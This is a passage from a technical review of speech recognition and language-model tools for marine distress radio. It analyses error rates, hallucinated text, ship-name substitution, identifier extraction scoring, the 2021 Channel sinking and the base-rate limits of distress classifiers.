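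The Irish Coast Guard's radio traffic is closer to distress work. *Parameter-Efficient finetuning of ASR models for maritime radio communications in Ireland* (2026) describes adapting a large version of Whisper with two hours of labelled data. *Contextual Biasing to Improve Domain-specific Custom Vocabulary Audio Transcription without Explicit Fine-Tuning* (Lall and Liu, 2024) describes steering Whisper towards a list of maritime words and place names. That study, in Singapore, used about 120 hours of recordings, including silences, from officers training in a ship simulator.

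| Source | Audio | General recogniser | Adapted or steered recogniser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atia and colleagues | Synthetic calls, 12 dB | 29.6% | Not tested |
| Atia and colleagues | Synthetic calls, 6 dB | 36.2% | Not tested |
| Fraunhofer CML | Real English and German VHF | 37.62% to 44.36%, three recognisers | 31.59% |
| *Parameter-Efficient finetuning of ASR models for maritime radio communications in Ireland* | Irish Coast Guard dataset | 62.8% | 28.12% |
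| Lall and Liu | Simulator exercises | 27.82% | 11.12% |

Before adaptation, Whisper made far more errors on the Irish data than on SeaAlert's noisier calls. Differences in Whisper version and scoring rules could explain part of the gap. Even so, a system that performs well on SeaAlert's "high" noise calls has not necessarily been tested on the worst audio that a coast station receives.

For comparison, *Voxtral* (2025) reports that Whisper large-v3 had error rates of 1.84% on clean read speech, 10.88% on a standard set of noisy recordings and 13.14% on telephone conversations. Telephone calls carry a similarly narrow range of frequencies, so bandwidth alone cannot explain the marine results.

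The Irish improvement is large for two hours of data, but the test was probably small. It is also unclear whether the data came from *IRCG VHF*, a public Irish Coast Guard collection that includes a speaker reading key words and phrases, such as "Mayday Relay" and "Search And Rescue", from a prepared sheet. If it did, the 28.12% may partly reflect how well Whisper learned a list of phrases, and unrehearsed calls could produce a higher error rate.

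The Singapore figures come from trainees in a simulator and are not entirely consistent, since another table in the paper gives 9.51% for what appears to be the same steered model. A later paper, *AI Meets Maritime Training* (Lall and Liu, 2025), reports about 91% accuracy for maritime speech recognition. Its recordings were of people reading a script into a microphone built into eye-tracking glasses. The result shows that software can learn maritime vocabulary in South-East Asian accents, but it was not measured on speech degraded by a radio channel. Phuong and colleagues worked on Singapore's actual radio communications in a study presented at the signal-processing conference ICASSP in April 2025.

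The general recognisers in these marine tests are several years old. Newer ones may do considerably better, but accents and specialist vocabulary still cause problems. *ASTRA* (2026), a paper on an air traffic training simulator, says that leading recognisers struggle with Singaporean accents and technical terms.

Some newer language models take audio directly, without a separate recogniser. This could help with distress calls because a conventional language model receives only the recogniser's text. If the recogniser transcribes a sound halfway between "March" and "Marsh" as "March", the language model receives no sign of the ambiguity. Atia and colleagues suggest audio models as future work for this reason. No one appears to have published a test of such a model on marine distress calls.

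### Text from an empty channel

A distress channel mostly carries static, silence and brief calls. Speech recognisers such as Whisper fill gaps with likely words, so they can produce a whole sentence when nobody has spoken. Lall and Liu cut the silences from their recordings before transcription "to prevent hallucinations".

Word error rate is badly suited to measuring how often a recogniser produces text when nobody has spoken. The rate divides errors by the number of words spoken, so it is undefined when that number is zero. A test like SeaAlert's, in which every recording contains a message, doesn't cover empty channels at all.

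When a recording contains speech, a very high word error rate can reveal added text. *CamSpokenNLI* (2026), a study of speech in Cameroon, notes that the rate can exceed 100%. Wrong and missing words together cannot outnumber the words spoken, so a rate above 100% means the model has added words. In *SEA-SpeechBench* (2026), which tests speech-understanding models on South-East Asian languages, results on one set of Singapore English recordings range from 5% to 411%. At 411%, the output contains at least three added words for every word spoken. Because these recordings contain speech, they do not show how often a model produces text when there is none.

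No one appears to have published how often speech recognition software invents text from marine radio noise. The rate would need to be extremely low. A day contains 8,640 ten-second segments, so if software invented a message in one segment in a thousand, a single receiver would produce about nine false messages a day, and a centre with 20 receivers would get more than 170. Most might be harmless fragments. But a system that highlights words such as "help" and "sinking", as the one in Gothenburg did, would draw the officer's attention to false messages containing those words. Adapting a recogniser on recordings of distress calls could make such messages more likely, because it would raise the probability the recogniser assigns to distress phrases.

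The usual remedy is a voice activity detector, a small program that passes on only the stretches of audio it judges to contain speech. Its sensitivity is hard to set because a stricter setting keeps out more static but may also discard a faint call from a distant ship. A useful test would run the whole system on many hours of ordinary channel noise and count false messages per hour, then repeat the run with weak calls mixed in and count how many it lost. Both counts are needed because a system that ignored all audio would produce no false messages.

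### Local voices and local names

A rescue centre can improve a recogniser by fine-tuning it, which means training it further on local recordings, but results differ sharply. In Ireland, the most successful method was Low-Rank Adaptation, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of added values. Wee and colleagues fine-tuned Whisper on air traffic recordings with South-East Asian accents and reached an error rate of 9.82%. In Singapore, however, fine-tuning made every version of Whisper worse, raising the medium model's error rate from 27.82% to 31.37%.

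Lall and Liu attribute this result to their small dataset, which let the models learn its peculiarities instead of general patterns. Their learning rates, which control how much a model changes at each training step, may also have contributed. The rates were 0.005 to 0.01, hundreds of times higher than is usual for fine-tuning Whisper. Their result is therefore weak evidence against fine-tuning.

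Adapting a recogniser to one group of speakers can also make it less accurate for others. Wee and colleagues describe an Airbus system that got worse at familiar accents after training on Chinese-accented speech. A centre that adapts its recogniser to local fishermen should check that it still works for Filipino or Ukrainian officers on passing ships. Noise reduction carries a similar risk. Wee and colleagues used it, but cite evidence that it can make transcription worse, presumably because it removes some speech along with the static.

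Extra training particularly improves the recognition of names. *Refining maritime Automatic Speech Recognition by leveraging synthetic speech* (2024) trained a recogniser on general human speech mixed with synthetic speech containing regional ship and place names, then tested it on real radio traffic from the port of Hamburg. The word error rate fell by 13.46 percentage points, while recall, the share of spoken names that the recogniser found, rose by 41.57 points for ships and 38.65 for locations. This is better evidence for synthetic speech than SeaAlert offers, because the test recordings were real. It does not show whether the recogniser would do as well with ship names missing from the training speech.

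A centre can also give the recogniser a list of names while it is running, most simply by putting them in Whisper's opening prompt. According to Lall and Liu, that prompt holds at most 224 tokens (words or pieces of words), and tokens near the end have more influence. The names of all the ships on AIS in a busy strait would not fit.

Lall and Liu instead added a network that uses a tree of word beginnings. If the list contains "antenna", "anchor" and "alarm", all three start on the same branch, and "antenna" and "anchor" share it for one more letter. As Whisper writes a word piece by piece, the network looks up which pieces could come next on the tree and estimates how likely each is. If a listed option passes a set threshold, the software uses it. Otherwise, it keeps Whisper's choice. With a list drawn from the standard phrases and sea charts, the software correctly changed "Capital control"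 to "Keppel Control" and "brownie" to "Brani".

The same mechanism can produce the wrong ship's name. Suppose the flooding has cut power to the *Marsh Harrier*'s AIS, so its name is missing from the list, but another ship in the area, the *Marsh Warbler*, is on it. Static covers the second half of the *Marsh Harrier*'s name, and the software prints "Marsh Warbler". The officer finds that ship on the AIS display, with a position and a course, and takes this as confirmation. The match confirms nothing, because the software took the name from AIS. Small boats are most exposed to this error because many of them do not carry AIS.

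The threshold is supposed to prevent this. Lall and Liu report that their system fell back on Whisper's output only 6% of the time, which they take as a sign that the list was comprehensive. That inference is reasonable for trainees using standard phrases in a known port. On a distress channel, a low figure could also mean that the software was replacing unfamiliar names with familiar ones. *marFM 2.0* (Nakilcioglu, 2025) presents a version of the Fraunhofer recogniser with more ship names and places in its vocabulary, so the risk is relevant to tools that rescue centres might buy.

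Developers could deliberately leave the calling ship off the list of ship names given to the software and count how often it prints another ship's name. Until they have done so, a rescue centre would be wise to also display a transcript made without the list, so that the officer can see when the two transcripts differ on the caller's name.

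## Getting the vessel's identity and position right

Once a call is transcribed, the watch officer mainly needs to know which vessel is calling and where it is. Both facts depend on short strings of letters and digits, which radio noise easily garbles. An officer can still use a transcript with "slight snow" in place of "slight swell", but one wrong digit in an MMSI can identify a different ship.

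### What SeaAlert asked the model to find

Atia and colleagues tested extraction on the noisier SeaAlert transcripts. They used GPT-4o-mini, which had also written the messages, to extract the vessel name, call sign, MMSI, position, persons on board, nature of the incident and signal word. They gave it no worked examples. They set its temperature, which controls the randomness of its word choice, to 0 so that the same transcript would produce nearly the same answer every time. The model had to return the fields in a fixed format, with null for anything missing from the transcript.

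The instructions also required the model to read "tree" as 3 and "niner" as 9, and to correct maritime terms from context, such as changing "Vesal" to "Vessel". These corrections are useful, but a model allowed to correct odd words may also replace an unusual ship's name, and the output has no field for marking which values the model changed.

The alternative was a set of pattern-matching rules, which search for text in an expected form and so break easily. In one transcript, the recogniser had turned "MMSI 123456789" into "MMS-I-123,456,789". The rules failed on the message, but GPT-4o-mini recovered the number. The model did better than the rules on every field, and its relative lead was largest for the MMSI, call sign and position, where the rules hardly worked.

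Part of that lead may reflect weak rules, since a few more lines of code to strip out commas and hyphens would have found the nine digits. Rules also have the advantage that they can only copy digits from the transcript, while a language model can make up missing ones. An accuracy score does not show this difference. A developer could let the model locate the number and then use ordinary code to check that its digits are in the transcript in the same order. This check would stop the model from adding errors, but it would not catch those made by the speech recogniser.

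Atia and colleagues had a second model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, extract the same fields from all 1,872 transcripts to find out how much information survived the noise. A human reviewer then checked 48 of them, 12 from each severity class, against the details stored when the messages were written.

| Field | Consistent with the stored details | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of incident | 44 of 48 | 91.7% |
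| Location | 44 of 48 | 91.7% |
| Signal word | 27 of 36 | 75.0% |
| Persons on board | 35 of 48 | 72.9% |
| Vessel name | 23 of 48 | 47.9% |
| MMSI | 9 of 47 | 19.1% |
| Call sign | 8 of 48 | 16.7% |

These figures estimate what anyone could recover from the transcripts and are not GPT-4o-mini's scores. The order makes sense because several words, such as "water" and "pumps", can indicate flooding, so losing one does little harm, whereas every digit of an MMSI is needed. SeaAlert's sample messages also include the MMSI only once, while a caller who follows the treaty format after a DSC alert gives it twice, so a listener can compare the two.

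The lowest rates may understate performance. The reviewer had an MMSI to check for 47 of the 48 messages, yet two of the four sample messages in the paper contain neither an MMSI nor a call sign. If the stored details include numbers that were never in the messages, some of the failures were not caused by noise. Anyone with the public dataset could check this by searching each message for its stored MMSI.

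### Why wrong numbers pass

GPT-4o-mini's own scores have the opposite problem, because the scoring accepts wrong identifiers. For every field except persons on board, Atia and colleagues used fuzzy matching, which measures how similar two pieces of text are on a scale from 0 to 100. They counted 70 or more as correct. For two strings of equal length, the usual formula is:

Score = 100 × 2 × matching characters / total characters in both strings

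Suppose the *Marsh Harrier*'s MMSI is 232 914 605 and the model returns 232 514 609, having confused "nine" and "five" twice. Seven of the nine digits match, so the score is 100 × 2 × 7 / 18, or 78, and the answer passes. All 2,997 numbers that differ from the right one in only one or two digits would pass.

The test can also accept wrong names and positions. "Marsh Warbler" scores 77 against "Marsh Harrier", which is high enough to pass. A latitude of "64 degrees 12 minutes north" scores 96 against "54 degrees 12 minutes north", although the two are 600 nautical miles apart. The test's fuzzy matching compares the shorter string with the most similar part of the longer one, so "Marsh" alone would score 100.

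In the paper's sample extraction, the true call sign was ABC1234, but GPT-4o-mini returned "ABC-134-MMS-I-123", which mixes a damaged call sign with the start of the MMSI. This scores about 86 by the same method. Atia and colleagues describe the errors in the call sign and vessel name as minor, which is fair for comparing two methods, but a watch officer who typed that call sign into a register would find nothing.

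The scoring also never rewards leaving a field blank. If the stored details include an MMSI, a blank counts as wrong, while a guess might be right. If they do not, the test skips the field, so an invented MMSI does not lower the score. A model tuned to do well on this test would learn to fill in every field.

A better test would require an exact match for the MMSI and call sign, and measure position errors in nautical miles. It would also report right answers, blanks and wrong answers separately. A tool that gets 40% of MMSIs right and leaves the rest blank is more useful to an officer than one that gets 60% right and 40% wrong, because the officer can ask the caller for a missing number but may not notice a wrong one.

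### Which numbers can reveal an error

A ship's MMSI consists of a three-digit country prefix (such as 232 to 235 for the United Kingdom) and six digits for the individual ship. Software can reject a number whose prefix belongs to no country. But it should not require every caller's number to follow this format, because some handheld radios have numbers beginning with 8, and somebody in a liferaft may be using one.

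The MMSI has no check digit, a digit calculated from the others to reveal mistakes. If a single-digit error is equally likely in any of the nine places, two-thirds of such errors fall in the last six, where the prefix check cannot detect them. The result may well be another vessel's number. The prefix check rejects 123456789, the impossible number in SeaAlert's samples, so a system with this basic safeguard would lose marks on SeaAlert for refusing the answer scored as correct.

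Larger ships also have an IMO number, which stays with the ship for life, whereas the MMSI changes when the ship moves to another country's flag. The IMO number has seven digits, and the seventh is a check digit. To test 9074729, multiply the first six digits by 7, 6, 5, 4, 3 and 2, and add the results:

(9 × 7) + (0 × 6) + (7 × 5) + (4 × 4) + (7 × 3) + (2 × 2) = 139

The last digit of the total is 9, which matches the last digit of the IMO number. If a recogniser had printed 9084729, the total would be 144 and the check would fail. The check catches 56 of the 63 ways to get exactly one digit wrong. It would miss 9094729, for instance, because the total would be 149.

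The standard distress call does not include the IMO number, and most small boats do not have one. An officer could ask a large ship for it when the name and MMSI match different vessels, but asking in other cases would be a poor use of time.

DSC offers much stronger protection. ITU's *Digital selective-calling system for use in the maritime mobile service* (2023) specifies that the radio sends an alert's digits in pairs. Each pair is encoded as seven information bits, followed by three check bits that give the number of zeros among the seven. The *Marsh Harrier*'s MMSI starts with the pair 23, which is 0010111 in binary. This has three zeros, so the check bits encode the number 3. If static flips one of the seven bits, the receiver counts two or four zeros instead of three and detects the error.

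Two bits flipped in opposite directions would leave the count used to check a character unchanged, so the radio sends each character twice, with four other characters in between. A brief burst of noise is then unlikely to corrupt both copies. A check character at the end covers the whole message. When a DSC alert has arrived intact, there is little reason to take the MMSI from a speech transcript. The alert can also carry a code for the type of emergency, such as flooding, fire or sinking, if the crew selected one.

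These checks protect the number during transmission, but they can't correct a radio that was set up wrongly. If the owner of a used yacht never reprogrammed its radio, the alert will carry the previous boat's MMSI without error. The spoken name may then be the only sign of the mistake.

### Looking up what the caller said

Details in a transcript become more useful when software compares them with other records. A careful lookup for the *Marsh Harrier* could work as follows.

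1. The software stores the name, call sign, MMSI and position as it heard them, with the time and a link to the audio. Nothing it finds later overwrites these values.
2. It checks their form. If the MMSI has eight digits or an impossible prefix, it displays the number as heard, marks it as faulty and prompts the officer to ask again.
3. It searches recent DSC alerts for the same MMSI. An exact match links the voice on channel 16 to the alert on channel 70. If the numbers differ by a digit or two but the times and positions agree, it may suggest the DSC number, labelled as coming from the alert.
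4. It looks up the MMSI on AIS and compares the name, call sign and position there with what the caller said. It also searches for the spoken name separately, in case the MMSI was wrong.
5. It searches ITU's database of ship stations and national registers, which can identify vessels that are not transmitting on AIS. Some registers include an emergency contact, whom the centre can telephone to ask whether the ship is at sea.

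Software that compares two positions needs to allow for the time between them. At 12 knots, the *Marsh Harrier* covers 0.4 nautical miles in two minutes. If the DSC alert carries a fresh satellite position and the mate's spoken position two minutes later is eight miles away, one of them is wrong. A position that the crew entered by hand hours earlier may simply be out of date, so the software needs to account for the age of each position as well as the distance between them.

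When records disagree, the officer should see both values and where each came from, but resolving the disagreement should not delay sending help. A DSC identity is usually more trustworthy than a transcribed one. But if the caller clearly gives a different ship's name, there may be two ships in distress, and the software should keep two incidents open until somebody confirms that they are the same. If the officer cannot resolve a conflict over position by asking the caller, the search should cover both positions.

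The software should leave a field blank when nobody gave the detail and no exact match supplies it. A similar name on a list is not enough to fill it. The software should also distinguish a detail the caller never gave from one that static obscured, because the officer would ask "What is your MMSI?" in the first case and "Say again your MMSI" in the second.

Records that share a source can agree and still be wrong. DSC and AIS equipment on the same ship often takes its position from the same satellite receiver, so a fault in that receiver gives both the same wrong position. Similarly, if the speech recogniser took a ship's name from an AIS list, finding that name in AIS doesn't confirm that it was heard correctly, so the lookup should use a transcript made without the list.

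No one appears to have published a test of a language model using this kind of lookup on distress calls. Such a test would need to include outdated register entries and ships with similar names, because with only accurate records the lookup would rarely have a conflict to resolve.

### Callers without an identity to look up

For many small boats, most of these steps provide no information. A caller on a borrowed dinghy may be using a handheld VHF without DSC, have no AIS, and not know whether the boat has a name. Software designed around a ship's identity will either leave most of the form empty or push the caller towards the closest match in a register.

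A better record for such a call gives the caller a reference number and lists whatever could distinguish the boat: its colour and length, the number of adults and children, where and when it set out, what the caller can see, and any phone number. A radio bearing can help when there are no coordinates. The officer then has to work out which calls come from the same boat, and whether a boat that rescuers found is the one that called. A disaster in the English Channel showed that mistakes here can be fatal.

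### The Channel disaster of 24 November 2021

On the night of 23 to 24 November 2021, an inflatable boat carrying at least 33 people from France towards England filled with water. Only two survived. The people on board called for help by mobile phone, and no language model was involved. *Report on the investigation into the flooding and partial sinking* (2023), by Britain's Marine Accident Investigation Branch (MAIB), reconstructs how the Dover rescue centre tried to match the calls to boats. It lists the vessel's name as "Unnamed" and its IMO number as "Not applicable".

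The coastguard at Dover gave each reported boat a letter. At 00:26, the port's operations officer told the coastguard that the port had received a call for help, and the coastguard opened incident Alpha. When another call came from the same phone number at 01:36, the coastguard opened incident Foxtrot, and it did not close Alpha as a duplicate until shortly after 03:00. Ordinary software that compared phone numbers could have linked the two calls immediately.

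The boat that later sank was incident Charlie. French rescuers had reported 33 people aboard, including 13 women and eight children. In a call that began at 01:48 and lasted about 20 minutes, somebody on the boat said there were 40 people aboard. Dover associated four phone numbers with the incident. The mission coordinator, who was in charge of the search, linked another call at 02:32 to Charlie by recognising the earlier caller's voice in the background.

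At 03:06, a caller reported 35 people on a sinking boat, and at 03:12, another caller said they were in the water. According to MAIB, the coastguard neither linked these calls to an open incident nor created new incidents for them.

A phone on the boat sent the coastguard a new position by WhatsApp at 02:21, but the coastguard did not record it as Charlie's position until 03:28. Meanwhile, it kept broadcasting a Mayday relay based on the 02:01 position. The two positions were about 0.9 nautical miles (1.6 kilometres) apart, and visibility at a nearby lightvessel that night was 1,000 metres. Transcription could not have fixed this, because the position arrived as data on a mobile phone that was not connected to the centre's main systems.

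The *Valiant*, a Border Force cutter, then found three boats, none of which matched Charlie. The first was stationary but not taking on water. Its 35 occupants included 13 minors and two females counted as adults, and they said they had not called the coastguard. The second was grey, under way and carried 31 males. Sir Ross Cranston, chair of the Cranston Inquiry (2026), said in its closing statement that the *Valiant* had taken on 98 people in all, which leaves 32 for the third boat.

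Official accounts differ on which boat the coastguard mistook for Charlie. MAIB found that the coastguard had assumed it was the first boat. The Cranston Inquiry (2026), a public inquiry that heard from staff and a survivor, concluded that the coordinator had taken the second boat to be Charlie but had not written this down or told colleagues. The written records named the first. The day shift relied on the handover and the incorrect records, and formally closed the incident.

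Nobody searched for the people in the water between 06:46, when the *Valiant* stopped looking, and 12:57, when the coastguard learned that a fishing vessel had found bodies. The Cranston Inquiry concluded that an adequate search that day would have saved more lives. It blamed systemic failings, including two that better matching software would not have fixed: overwhelmed staff and a widespread belief in the coastguard that callers from small boats exaggerated their distress.

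A language model could still have made the contradictions harder to miss. Callers and French rescuers gave 33, 35 and 40 as the number on board, and the three recovered boats held 35, 31 and 32. A matching rule loose enough to treat the reports of 33 and 40 as the same boat would also have matched all three recovered boats. The number of women was more useful, because Charlie was supposed to have 13 and the second boat had none. A model could extract such details from the calls and list them beside the description of each boat found, with the differences at the top.

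Wrongly splitting one boat's calls into two incidents, which the coordinator warned callers about, wastes time and may send rescuers after a boat that does not exist. Wrongly merging two boats' calls into one incident can end the search for one of the boats. Software can therefore suggest that calls belong together, but it should never close an incident. Before closing one, an officer should have positive evidence from the recovered boat, such as a passenger who remembers the call or a phone with the caller's number.

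A caller's silence should not count as evidence of rescue. The phone that had sent the 02:21 position rang the coastguard at 03:12, but nobody answered. Dover sent the phone a message at 03:33, but MAIB found no record that it was delivered. A call to the phone at 04:16 went unanswered. MAIB estimates that the people on board entered the water between 03:12 and 03:33. A display of each phone's last contact time would at least have shown the officers that Charlie's callers had gone silent before the *Valiant* reached any boat.

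The Cranston Inquiry recommended that the coastguard invest "at pace" in technology for reconciling duplicate incidents, and the government accepted this in July 2026. The *Cranston Inquiry Report* (2026), the Department for Transport's interim response, explains that the usual ways of establishing identity and position do not work for unregistered boats with no distinctive markings. The coastguard now gives each caller a unique reference and matches it to a boat at the time of rescue. Since February 2022, it has also used a web-based system that translates WhatsApp messages and collects positions and video from callers' phones.

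Software for this matching is still at the exploratory stage. The Department for Transport says that a programme to modernise the coastguard's control systems, launched in October 2025, will be an opportunity to see what suppliers can offer, and that the coastguard's parent agency is seeking help from academics. The records of that November night would make a demanding test. They contain several boats with similar numbers of people, callers who changed phones, and a stricken boat that nobody found in time. A system could score well on linking duplicate calls and still repeat the mistake that ended the search, which was to merge the stricken boat with another.

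## Telling distress from drills, relays and routine traffic

A rescue centre can match a call to a boat only after a person or software has recognised it as a call for help. MAYDAY calls share channel 16 with radio checks, weather warnings and ships calling each other about passing or berthing. A classifier is software that sorts messages into categories. For marine radio, these are usually distress, urgency and safety, which each have a signal word, and routine, which covers everything else.

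Some mistakes between these categories are much more serious than others. Labelling a distress call as routine can lead to deaths, while labelling it as urgency does less harm because the call still appears near the top of the screen. An officer can catch most false alarms by replaying a recording, which takes a few seconds. False alarms become expensive when nobody catches them before rescuers set out. WOSU's *False Distress Calls On Great Lakes Have Tripled This Year* (2017) gives US Coast Guard estimates of about $4,500 to launch a response boat and as much as $16,000 an hour for a helicopter search.

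These costs determine how sure the software needs to be. If F is the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of missing a real call, an alarm is worthwhile when the probability of distress, p, is high enough:

p > F / (F + M)

If missing a real call is 10,000 times as bad as replaying a recording for nothing, the software should flag any message with more than about a 1 in 10,000 chance of being distress. Launching a helicopter takes far more resources than replaying a recording, so it calls for a higher threshold. This calculation leaves out how a stream of false alarms affects an officer's attention.

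Human dispatchers already err heavily towards false alarms. In *EMCC dispatch priority for trauma patients in Norway*, which covers 3,633 patients from 2019 and 2020, ambulance dispatchers gave high priority to 85% of the severely injured and 89% of the others. Everyone in the study was hurt badly enough to be in a trauma registry, so the 89% figure would be lower for ordinary calls.

### Three classifiers on clean text

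Atia and colleagues trained classifiers on 1,310 of their artificial messages, used 281 to choose between models, and tested the chosen ones on another 281, about 70 from each category. The simplest was a keyword rule, which looks only for a signal word and labels a message routine if it finds none. Logistic regression learns a weight for each word and adds up the weights, ignoring word order. RoBERTa, a 2019 language model far smaller than today's chatbots, takes account of how the words in a message relate to one another.

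Accuracy is the share of all messages that a classifier labels correctly. Recall for distress is the share of real distress messages that it labels as distress, while precision is the share of its distress labels that are right. The F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the four categories, with each category counting equally.

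| Classifier | Accuracy, clean text | Distress recall, clean text | Macro-F1, clean text | Macro-F1, medium noise | Macro-F1, high noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rule | 57.3% | Not reported | 0.585 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Logistic regression | 68.0% | 0.843 | 0.674 | 0.427 | 0.423 |
| RoBERTa | 67.6% | 0.80 | 0.670 | 0.619 | 0.595 |

On text free of radio noise and transcription errors, RoBERTa missed about 14 of 70 distress messages and logistic regression missed 11. The F1 scores imply that each also labelled 14 or 15 of the other 211 messages as distress, a false-positive rate of about 7%. Atia and colleagues say that the classifiers rarely missed a distress message containing an explicit signal word. The misses were therefore mostly calls without one, where a second opinion would help an officer most.

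The keyword rule's score depends as much on the dataset as on the rule. Routine messages never contain a signal word, so the rule should have got all 70 or so of them right. Its accuracy corresponds to 161 correct answers, so it got about 91 of the other 211 messages right. More than half of those 211 must have lacked a signal word that the rule could find. If real callers say MAYDAY more often than the callers in the dataset, the rule will do better on a real channel.

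Some of the remaining errors may involve messages with no clear correct label. Each message's label is the severity that the researchers asked GPT-4o-mini to write, and no rescuer had to confirm it. One sample labelled safety describes a fishing vessel adrift with five people on board and asks nearby ships to assist if able. Without the word SECURITE, an officer might reasonably treat it as urgent. Both models labelled only about half of the urgency and safety messages correctly, and most often mislabelled the others as routine. The second half of the training data brought little improvement, which would be consistent with a problem in the labels. Watch officers' scores on the same messages would show how much better a classifier could do, but Atia and colleagues do not report any.

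The tie between the two trained models may also be partly due to chance. Over five rounds of training and testing on different portions of the remaining data, RoBERTa averaged a macro-F1 of 0.744 and logistic regression 0.700.

### What noise changed

On transcripts of the noisiest speech, macro-F1 fell by 37% for logistic regression and 11% for RoBERTa. A paired comparison on the same messages showed that this gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Atia and colleagues conclude that RoBERTa is more robust, which is true for the four categories taken together.

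The results don't clearly favour RoBERTa, the language model, for detecting distress. Most of the fall for logistic regression came from the safety category, where its F1 score dropped from 0.655 to below 0.1. For distress, both models' F1 scores dropped by only 0.05, leaving logistic regression very slightly ahead. The paper's supplement also gives the probability that a model rates a random distress message as more likely to be distress than a random message of another kind. At high noise, this was 0.932 for logistic regression and 0.899 for RoBERTa. The difference could be due to chance, since there are only about 70 distress messages, but a centre that mainly wants to avoid missing a MAYDAY has no reason to prefer the language model based on these results.

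### Removing the signal word

Another experiment measured how much the models rely on MAYDAY, PAN PAN and SECURITE by replacing each with a neutral placeholder. Both models, when trained and tested on the original text, did much better on messages with a signal word than on those without. Masking these words in both training and testing lowered overall performance and narrowed the gap between the two kinds of message. RoBERTa outperformed the other model in this masked condition.

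In the hardest version, the models trained on the original text and were tested on masked messages. This is closer to real use, where static may remove a word the model has learned to expect. RoBERTa did no worse than when it had trained on masked text. Logistic regression got worse again, and did worse on messages that had originally contained a signal word than on those that never had one. It had probably put so much weight on the word MAYDAY that the rest of such a message had little effect on its prediction.

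Replacing signal words with a placeholder makes part of this test too easy. Routine messages have no signal words, so a model trained on masked text can learn that a placeholder means the message is not routine. Static that obscures a word on the radio leaves no such marker. A fairer test would delete the signal words or replace them with the garbled versions that speech recognisers produce.

### Fifteen trap messages

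Atia and colleagues also wrote 15 messages by hand to mislead the classifiers, including drills, relays and denials such as "no distress".

| Type of message | Number | Logistic regression correct | RoBERTa correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Drill | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Relay | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Ambiguous | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Real emergency, no signal word | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 15 | 4 | 6 |

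Random guessing among four categories would get about four messages right. RoBERTa got only two more messages right, far too few to show that it is better. Three failures on drills also don't show that a model always fails on them, because a classifier that handled 63% of drills correctly would still get three in a row wrong about one time in twenty. The researchers call the set diagnostic and suggest at least 30 to 50 examples of each type.

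The drill result is still a useful warning, because a drill message contains nearly all the words of a real distress call and perhaps one phrase that marks it as a drill. But a model trained to look for that phrase may learn that "drill" means routine, and so classify "this is not a drill" or a report of a real injury during an exercise as routine. Treating a drill as real usually does less harm than treating a real emergency as a drill, so software could label messages that mention a drill "possible drill" and leave them at the top of the screen.

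Relays and replies need a category that SeaAlert does not have. The acknowledgement of the *Marsh Harrier*'s call, any relay of it and the order for radio silence all contain the word MAYDAY. A keyword rule would label them all as distress, although none signals a new emergency. A classifier for live use would have to distinguish a new incident from traffic about a known one, and avoid attaching an unrelated second MAYDAY to the first.

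### When almost every message is routine

A quarter of SeaAlert's messages are distress calls. On a real channel the share is tiny, and this changes what an alarm means. Suppose one transmission in 1,000 is a distress call, and a classifier has a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. Both rates are close to RoBERTa's on clean text. Out of 100,000 transmissions:

- 100 are distress calls, of which the classifier flags 80 and misses 20.
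- 99,900 are not, of which it wrongly flags 5% (4,995).
- Of 5,075 alarms, 80 are real, or about 1.6%.

Better recall would hardly raise the share of alarms that are real, which would be only 2.0% even if the classifier caught every distress call. For half of the alarms to be real at 80% recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.08%. Accuracy is misleading here because software that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate.

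Whether 1.6% is acceptable depends on the use. It would be intolerable for a siren, which would be wrong 62 times out of 63. An officer catching up on missed calls would replay about 63 ten-second recordings for each real one, which takes under 11 minutes and may be worth doing after a busy night.

The one-in-1,000 figure is an assumption, and no count from a real channel appears to be public. The false-positive rate may also be higher than it would be on a real channel, because some of SeaAlert's false alarms were urgent messages, which are rare on real channels too. Emergency telephone lines provide measured figures for comparison. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations* (Lee, Kim and Chang, 2026) describes a randomised trial of software that detects cardiac arrest from emergency calls. The software caught 85.0% of cases and wrongly flagged 2.6%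 of other calls, but only 17.8% of its alarms were right. Those figures imply that about one call in 150 was a cardiac arrest. The alerts did not significantly improve dispatchers' recognition of cardiac arrests.

Rarity also affects how an officer should interpret a model's confidence. A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 90% of the labels it gives with 90% confidence are right. Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of predictions with similar confidence, with larger groups counting for more. If a model is 90% confident about each of 100 messages and labels 70 correctly, the gap for that group is 0.20. At high noise, the error was 0.068 for RoBERTa and 0.236 for logistic regression, so RoBERTa's confidence was much more trustworthy. Atia and colleagues deserve credit for measuring calibration,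 which none of the 11 model-development studies reviewed by Lee and colleagues did.

Good calibration on SeaAlert would not carry over to a real channel. Suppose a model gives a message a 90% chance of being distress, or odds of 9 to 1. In SeaAlert the odds before reading any message are 1 to 3, so reading the message has raised them by a factor of 27. On a channel where one message in 1,000 is distress, the starting odds are 1 to 999, and the same factor gives a probability of 2.6%. Real routine traffic may be easier to recognise than SeaAlert's non-distress messages, which would raise this figure. A developer would still have to recalibrate the model on ordinary traffic before showing an officer a percentage.

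### How many real alerts are false

Rescue centres already receive many false alarms from the distress button. According to the US Coast Guard's *Atlantic Area GMDSS Yearly Statistics*, only 10 of the 1,526 DSC alerts counted from 1996 to 1999 involved real distress. In 1999, 9 of 657 did, or 1.4%, which is about as low as the share of real alerts from the classifier in the worked example. These figures date from the system's first years, when crews were still learning to use it.

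More recent figures are harder to interpret. The US Coast Guard's *Analysis of VHF DSC cases* (2021) covers 152 rescue cases in 2019 that began with an alert from a VHF radio. The coastguard sent no boats or aircraft for 76% of the cases and notifications analysed. The most common reason for closing a case was accidental activation, and some radios had sent an alert when they were switched on. However, 71% of the cases came with no position, so some of the alerts that led to no dispatch may have been real emergencies that nobody could find. If a developer trained a model on these records and labelled every alert that led to no dispatch "false", the model could learn to ignore people in distress.

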